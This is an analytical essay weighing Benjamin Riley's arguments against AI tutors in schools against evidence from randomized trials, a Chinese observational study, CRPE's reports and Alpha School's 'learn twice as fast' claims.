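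- In the mythic phase, hundreds of thousands of years later, people began to speak. They could now tell stories about creation and death, and build shared explanations of the world.
- In the theoretic phase, which Riley dates to perhaps 10,000 years ago, people began to store knowledge outside their heads in writing. That made formal schooling possible. (The oldest writing that archaeologists have found is only a little over 5,000 years old.)

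In Riley's account, children come to school with minds shaped by a very long history of watching, copying and listening to other people. He said on My EdTech Life's *Episode 300 Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley* that learning from one another makes humans unique, and he fears that generative AI and personalized learning will separate people from one another.

The third phase, which includes writing, is a problem for Riley's argument. Writing is too recent for our minds to have evolved for it, yet schools exist largely to teach it. A book also lets a child learn from someone who died centuries ago. Riley could answer that children mostly need a person to teach them to read. That's true, but schools could have a teacher present when children use AI, without removing it from the classroom. Donald told Riley that "The intelligence of AI is human intelligence." He meant to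 deny that machines are intelligent, but if he's right, a pupil questioning an LLM is learning indirectly from other people, much as she does from a library. He hasn't yet decided whether AI begins a fourth phase.

Riley returned to evolution in October 2026 in an essay called "Our minds did not evolve for AI". In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) accepted most of the essay's evolutionary account of human thinking but objected to its picture of computation, which divides cognition into attention, reasoning, decision making, working memory and long-term memory. Modern AI "doesn't work like that at all", he wrote. He thought an AI probably could work the way Riley says humans do, but he couldn't see why it would, because it is "the human brain that struggles against evolutionary limitations, not AI".

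That is a good reply to anyone who infers the limits of machines from the history of our species, but it does little to weaken the argument about classrooms, because pupils have to learn with human brains, which have limitations.

### Forests, breweries and humane schooling

In "Seeing like a school", Riley borrows an analogy from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony replaced natural woodland with forests planned for timber and firewood. The first generation of trees did well, and other states copied the method. The second-generation trees were much smaller, because the planners had disrupted relations among soil, fungi, insects and plants that nobody fully understood. Riley thinks enthusiasts for education technology strip human diversity out of schools in the same way.

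If he's right, good test scores in the first few years wouldn't be very reassuring, since the first trees grew well too. This is a reason to watch for slow harms, not evidence of them, and people could say the same about every new teaching method, including the good ones. The analogy also fits ordinary schools uncomfortably well. They sort children by age, sit them in rows and prepare them all for the same test, which promoters of personalized learning used to complain about.

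Riley's other analogy, the crowded tables outside a brewery on a fine day, is about preference. On the day the essay appeared, Downes objected that something can feel natural without being natural, and can be natural without being good. If pupils avoid effort whenever they can, as Riley's own second ground holds, their preferences are also a poor guide to what teaches them most. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard reported an experiment in which physics students learned more from classes where they worked through problems, but felt they had learned more from polished lectures.

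Preference still matters in one way, because pupils learn nothing from software they won't use. Riley could argue that children work harder for a teacher whose approval they want, which is a claim about motivation that trials could test.

A chatbot may also not feel unnatural. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, suggests that throughout our evolution only living beings could hold a fluent conversation, so our brains treat fluency as a sign of a person even when we know we're talking to a machine. If this hypothesis is true, children may take to an AI tutor more readily than Riley's brewery example suggests, which would weaken his argument, but they may also trust it more than they should, which would support it. It would also weaken the case for his guide, because Macrine thinks that redesigning chatbots will help but educating their users won't.

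The rest of Riley's essay is more about ethics than about how much pupils learn. He follows the cognitive scientist MJ Crockett, who argues that ethics is a kind of know-how that people develop by living and acting in a body. Riley concludes that a model can't have this know-how because it doesn't experience the world. He ends with the thought that "you change me and I change you", which partly explains the "humane schooling" he wants. In such schooling, teachers and pupils shape one another, and the diversity of the people in the room is part of what a school is for.

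Downes agrees with that line because he considers diversity and experience necessary for learning, though he denies that being natural has anything to do with it. People can value this kind of schooling whatever the test scores show. But that is mainly a reason to oppose a school without teachers, and a much weaker reason to oppose twenty minutes with an AI maths tutor in a school that has them.

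### The precedent of personalized learning

Riley trusts his judgement on AI tutors partly because he thinks he has been right before. By his account, enthusiasts a decade ago wanted algorithms to predict what pupils needed to learn, and software to let pupils decide when and how to learn it. He objected that this conflicted with how individuals learn and with schools' role in passing on a culture. He predicted that it would "fail, and fail spectacularly", and in 2024 he wrote that it largely had.

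His examples are real. AltSchool, a chain of private schools founded by a former Google executive, gave up running schools in 2019, and Riley told The 74 that other well-funded efforts had "withered on the vine". But a company can fail because its schools cost too much or parents lose patience, which wouldn't show that its pupils learned less. In 2017, the RAND Corporation reported that pupils at schools using personalized learning made slightly more progress in mathematics than similar pupils elsewhere, with no clear gain in reading. These results fell short of what promoters had promised, but they aren't a spectacular failure and don't confirm Riley's explanation.

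Riley's argument depends on this explanation, because he says AI tutoring will fail "for the same reasons". The older software mostly chose which exercise came next, while an LLM can answer a question in words, which removes at least one weakness of the old systems. Riley replies that nobody ten years ago said personalized learning needed a chatbot to work. He sees people committed to a vision who attach it to whatever technology comes along, and he now includes Alpha School among them.

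The record of such predictions favours Riley. In 1913, Thomas Edison expected films to make schoolbooks obsolete within a decade. Bill Gates said in April 2023 that AI would be as good a tutor as any human within 18 months. Almost two years after that deadline, LA School Report ran the headline *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026). Schools have good reason to be sceptical of the next such prediction, but Gates's missed deadline doesn't show that tutoring software can never help.

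### The exchange with Robin Lake

Robin Lake's Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), by contrast, expects AI to transform schools. CRPE's *Wicked Opportunities* (2024) asked whether schools would adapt to AI or "resist and ignore the inevitable". In her reply to Riley that July, Lake said she wanted to ask how educators would shape the transformation.

CRPE's report, which grew out of a meeting of more than 60 officials that April, came out on the same day as Riley's guide, and Toppo compared the two. CRPE recommended that one organization tell companies what schools want, because 18,000 districts sending "diffuse signals" would get bad products. On this view, if AI is coming anyway, schools that stay out leave the decisions to others. Lake wanted districts to share data with researchers, and states to encourage experiments while limiting the risks. Los Angeles had just taken a $6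 million chatbot offline after the company behind it lost most of its staff. Lake also worried about fairness, since suburban districts were more than twice as likely as urban or rural ones to train their teachers in AI.

Riley denies that AI in schools is inevitable. "We should question whether we want it to be ubiquitous", he told Toppo. He also found Lake's evidence weak. It included a study of teachers chatting on Facebook and companies' figures about their own products. Two of her sources were randomized controlled trials, but they tested AI that helped teachers, not AI tutors for children.

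His scepticism about evidence also applies to his own claims. He told Toppo that nobody could yet know whether the technology improved learning, because it was "hardly old enough". That same month he told Langreo that AI tutors would absolutely not be effective.

Events since then support Riley's view that schools can refuse AI. In October 2026, Casap wrote in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that a backlash against classroom AI was sweeping public schools. He thinks blanket bans will hurt children, and gives the example of New Mexico, which turned to Amira, an AI program that screens children's reading, after a court ordered the state in 2018 to do better by its most underserved pupils. Casap compares the backlash to the refusal of vaccines, which is unfair because vaccines have decades of strong evidence behind them. But he identifies a real problem with refusing "AI" as a whole,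 because doing so rules out programs that show teachers which children can't read yet as well as chatbots that write children's essays.

CRPE has moved somewhat closer to Riley on values. According to CRPE, participants in a group it convened concluded that the real risk is that education "will fail to define and protect what is most human". They still assumed that AI would shape education.

The two sides agree most on practical uses. Riley does not object to a teacher asking AI for a draft lesson plan, because she has the experience to decide how much of it to use. He expects AI to help with scheduling and grades, and thinks LLMs are well suited to making materials for pupils who are learning English. CRPE's report also recommended translation for these pupils.

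Riley's test for a lesson plan is whether the teacher can judge it, though he has also asked who has time to double-check everything. Translation often fails that test because a teacher who asks for a worksheet in Vietnamese usually can't read Vietnamese, so the pupil may be the first to find any mistake the model made.

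## What tutoring trials and Alpha School's results show

Riley said in 2024 that AI tutors were "absolutely not going to be effective". Several randomized controlled trials, one of which predates his claim, help test it. These trials assign people to groups by chance, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the treatment. The results depend heavily on whether the software gives pupils the answer, withholds it, or advises a human tutor.

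### Chatbots that give the answer

The trial that most supports Riley's critique took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about fifty mathematics classes to three groups. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, and the third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions. All three groups then sat an exam without AI.

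Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on the exam. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the exam gap as 0.19 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. A fall of that size would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

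Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", as Riley's argument from effort predicts. Better models won't fix this, because pupils will be even more tempted to rely on a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

Riley puts more weight on a study from China, which he presented as proof of long-term harm in *The 50 Percent Problem* (August 2026). David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed almost 27,000 pupils in grades 7 to 12. By June 2025, 81% had used generative AI for schoolwork, and about half of all pupils were handing their homework over to it completely. Most AI users spent about 45 minutes on homework that took other pupils an hour. They got higher homework marks but did about 20% worse on monthly closed-book exams. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated loss was 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance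 exam.

Riley gives the average loss on the monthly exams as 1.4 standard deviations, which would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Researchers have measured very few effects that large in schools, which is a reason for both alarm and suspicion. Nobody randomly assigned these pupils to use AI. A boy who is losing interest in school may start pasting his homework into a chatbot for that reason, and his marks might have fallen anyway. The pupils who never used AI scored about as well as pupils had before ChatGPT, so the exams hadn't become harder, but we still don't know how the AI users would have done without it.

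Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, objected that AI users who studied as long as non-users did equally well or better. Riley replied that adjusting for study time erases the main finding. He is right about the total harm, because if AI hurts pupils by shortening their homework, the adjustment leaves out that harm. Riley also learned from Strömberg that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month, so there is very little evidence that studious users gain anything.

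But Richards's comparison suggests that the harm may come from skipped work. If so, a tool that keeps pupils working might avoid it. Riley doesn't allow for this when he calls generative AI "fundamentally harmful" and "cognitive cancer". The Chinese pupils were using whatever chatbots they liked at home, which is very different from a lesson with a tutor.

### Tutors that hold the answer back

GPT Tutor, the hint-giving program in the Turkish trial, had guidance from teachers built into its instructions. Pupils who used it did 127% better than the textbook group during practice, but scored 0.01 standard deviations lower on the exam, which is no real difference. Holding back the answer removed nearly all the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that the tutor helped pupils learn.

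So this result supports Riley on effectiveness but counts against him on harm. It also shows that practice scores are weak evidence of learning. A company selling GPT Tutor could have truthfully advertised the 127% gain in practice scores, even though its customers would have got the same exam results as with a textbook.

The best-known favourable trial comes from Harvard, where Gregory Kestin and colleagues built a physics tutor on GPT-4. Every student took one lesson at home with the AI tutor and one in class, and half took them in the opposite order. The classes were a demanding comparison because students worked through problems instead of listening to a lecture. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, students still learned about twice as much with the AI tutor. *llm education*, an online collection of research notes, questions whether students at home could have used ChatGPT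 on the test.

That result contradicts the claim "absolutely not going to be effective" for at least one tool and one group of students. But those students were Harvard undergraduates, who are unusually good at studying alone, while Riley's argument is about children who avoid effort when they can.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The AI tutors were basic, each with only two sets of instructions, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning that the researchers could rule out a gap larger than 0.25 standard deviations in either direction. That margin is fairly wide. A gap about the size of the 0.19 loss in the Turkish trial could fit within it, though the two studies measure different things.

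This is the most direct evidence against Riley's view that a machine can't do a tutor's job, because it comes from a comparison with human tutors. It covers short-term gains on questions written for adults who have finished or nearly finished university.

A large trial at the University of Maryland had a worse result, but Riley's supporters shouldn't rely on it because few students used the AI tutor. The trial involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in the classes that had the tutor. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the chatbot, and about 40% of those used it just once. By the end of term, only two instructors had it in the mode that guides students towards an answer.

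If the whole effect came from the students who used the chatbot, each would have lost about 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or 2.5 standard deviations. That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, usually after asking the chatbot only a handful of questions. Perhaps offering the tool changed the classes in some other way, but the trial provides very little evidence about tutoring.

None of these trials gave younger pupils a carefully designed AI tutor for a whole school year. The Turkish pupils were teenagers, and they used the tutor for only four sessions. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) found very few thorough evaluations even of prominent products such as Khanmigo, and *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls the evidence from school science under ordinary conditions "comparatively sparse". Riley is right that nobody has shown AI tutors to work for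 children over the long run, but he also has no trial showing that they fail.

### AI that advises the teacher

Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might write next while chatting online with a pupil about a maths problem. The tutor can use the suggestion, change it or ignore it. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tested the program with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from underserved communities, giving it to a randomly chosen group of the tutors.

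Pupils whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the program asked more guiding questions and gave away the answer less often, which is roughly what Riley would want.

He doesn't object to AI that helps teachers, so the trial doesn't contradict his conclusion. But it does weaken one of his reasons, which is that LLMs can't respond sensibly to a pupil's mistake. The program has to do that to suggest a useful reply. He could answer that a person was there to reject the bad suggestions. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* similarly warns that even specially trained models may not reliably work out what a student needs without human oversight.

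That oversight takes time. In the research that produced the Minecraft lesson on circles, seven middle school teachers with 521 pupils between them used ChatGPT to adapt maths problems to pupils' interests. Aniefuna reports that the teachers had to spend extra time reworking its output. Pupils also wanted references to a particular game or character, and a problem about video games in general didn't interest them much.

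### Riley's objections to the research

Riley had already published an essay titled "Something rotten in AI research" in May 2025. In *The 50 Percent Problem* he complained that the field "is a mess", citing a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which could establish cause and effect.

An audit that autumn supported him. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education had found substantial benefits. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, so it can't be better than those studies. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, examined 14 of the meta-analyses and found impossible statistics and references to papers that didn't exist. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better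 than students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

One meta-analysis claimed that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 81st percentile. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), two Norwegian researchers asked for its retraction because of errors in the analysis and dubious studies in the sample, and the publisher agreed. *Color Me Confounded* points out a more ordinary problem: studies of ChatGPT often change the teaching method along with the technology. If the ChatGPT group also gets a better lesson, nobody can tell whether the lesson or ChatGPT made the difference.

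These complaints are mostly sound, but they don't apply to the Harvard trial or Tutor CoPilot, which randomly assigned people to proper comparison groups. Riley objects to studies of that kind for other reasons. He wrote that a trial with roughly 150 physics students "is not going to cut it". He also dismissed an experiment with about 200 undergraduates at Middlebury College, over two sessions a week apart, because it was nothing like the way most students use AI. He cares about lasting learning, which a test straight after a lesson can't measure.

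That is a fair objection to the Harvard trial and *StudentBench*, and to Tutor CoPilot, since its main result was mastery of individual lessons. But it applies just as much to the Turkish trial, which was also short and is some of the best evidence for Riley's side. The Chinese study covers years of ordinary use, as he wants, but lacks random assignment. Riley had three education researchers check its methods, and they approved. He would be more convincing if he were as critical of its weaknesses as he is of the Harvard trial's.

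### Alpha School and "2x" learning

Alpha School has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 private campuses. Riley put its fees at about $50,000 a year, and some campuses charge $75,000. Pupils spend two hours a day on academic work using software called Timeback, and the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Adults called guides motivate the pupils but don't plan lessons or mark homework.

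Alpha markets Timeback as an AI tutor. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, tried the software and describes it as a package of educational apps, with maths exercises, reading passages and questions matched to each pupil's level. That sounds closer to the personalized learning Riley opposed a decade ago than to a conversation with an LLM. Alpha's chief learning scientist, Carl Hendrick, also defends Timeback as personalized learning in Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* He says the system learns from hundreds of data points, such as whether a pupil paused or guessed, and over months builds a profile of each pupil that a teacher with 20 or 30 pupils would struggle to match.

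Alpha School advertises that its students "learn twice as fast as in traditional school". It measures this with MAP Growth, a standardized test that adjusts its questions to the student. For each student, the school looks up the median gain among students in the same grade with the same starting score. In Piper's example, an average third-grade reader might be expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter. If she gains 14, Alpha counts that as "2x" growth.

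The ratio becomes almost meaningless when the expected gain is small. A strong reader in ninth grade is expected to gain only 0.23 points between autumn and spring. If he gains 2 points, which could easily be chance, his growth is nearly "9x". The average for him and a pupil who grew at the expected rate would be about "5x". An Alpha parent told Piper that the school averages its figures this way.

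A New York Times analysis of data from Alpha, published on 23 October 2026, found that 42% of students had met the 2x standard in both mathematics and reading. About a fifth of the private school students had started at or below the national median in mathematics, and 37% of that group met the standard by winter. According to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*, the same analysis found that about half of the students up to eighth grade missed the target in mathematics and about one in five missed it in reading.

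These figures refute the advertisement, as Riley said at once, but they don't show that Alpha's pupils learn less than other children. The expected gain is a median, so half the pupils in an ordinary school fall short of it, and far fewer than half would double a 7-point gain. The ninth-grader's target is less than half a point, which nearly half of similar pupils anywhere would reach. We can't tell whether 42% is good or bad without knowing how many comparable children elsewhere meet the same standard. Riley also calls the test scores a particularly poor measure of learning at Alpha, because pupils race through the software to earn rewards. If he's right, the scores can't show that the teaching has failed either.

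The missing comparison matters even more for the claim about software. Suppose a group of average readers joins Alpha in third grade. Based on national figures, they would be expected to gain 7 points, but they gain 14, so the school reports 2x. Now suppose similar children, with parents just as rich and attentive, go to an ordinary private school nearby and gain 12. Alpha has added 2 points, though its growth figure suggests 7. If the other children had gained 15, Alpha would have slowed its pupils' progress but could still have advertised 2x.

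Even those 2 points might not come from the software. Alpha offers large prizes for doing well on the tests, which may make pupils try harder. Pupils also have the guides, the workshops and ambitious classmates. To isolate the software's effect, Alpha would have to randomly assign pupils to the software or to ordinary lessons, and give both groups the same guides, prizes and classmates. Piper suspects that the apps are not what makes the school work.

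Public schools are a better test of Alpha's platform because they can't select or remove pupils and don't offer Alpha's prizes. More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform. Houston's superintendent, whose district is trying it at two schools, told the Times that pupils were spending more time on the apps than planned and less on other activities. Piper also looked at Unbound Academy, a free charter school in Arizona built around Alpha's platform, and found its first-year results discouraging. Charter schools have selection effects too, since families may choose an unusual school because the last one went badly.

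### Riley's reports on the boot camp

In September 2026 Riley began a series of reports on the eight-week boot camp that opens Alpha's high school, at first using pupils' public posts. Alpha School's *Alpha High Bootcamp*, a website the school publicized when his first report came out, confirms the strangest details. It lists 18 tests. In one, pupils wear a heart-rate monitor while they listen to recorded criticism from their parents, and pass by bringing their heart rate back to within 10% of its resting level. In another, they must attract 100 followers online. The school says that pupils can try as often as they need to, that guides coach them throughout, and that failing and recovering teaches them not to take failure as a judgement of their worth. In a passage that Riley (2026) quotes in *FOLLOW-UP REPORT*, the school argues that preparing students to use social media well is better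 than shielding them from it.

Riley's later allegations are more serious. Riley (2026), in *FIFTH REPORT*, wrote that pupils were largely unsupervised during a three-day survival challenge on a ranch, and that one fell, was concussed and went to hospital by ambulance. He cited unnamed sources and an incident report from the local fire marshal's office, and said the sheriff's office had confirmed an open investigation, which doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. He also says the school has not answered his questions. These allegations concern how a school treats its pupils, not whether AI can teach. The boot camp task most relevant to that question gives pupils five days to teach themselves a unit of a college-level course, with no teacher or textbook provided. Pedro (2026), in *Third time's the charm*, recognized this as discovery learning, the minimally guided kind of teaching that Sweller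 warns against in his work on beginners.
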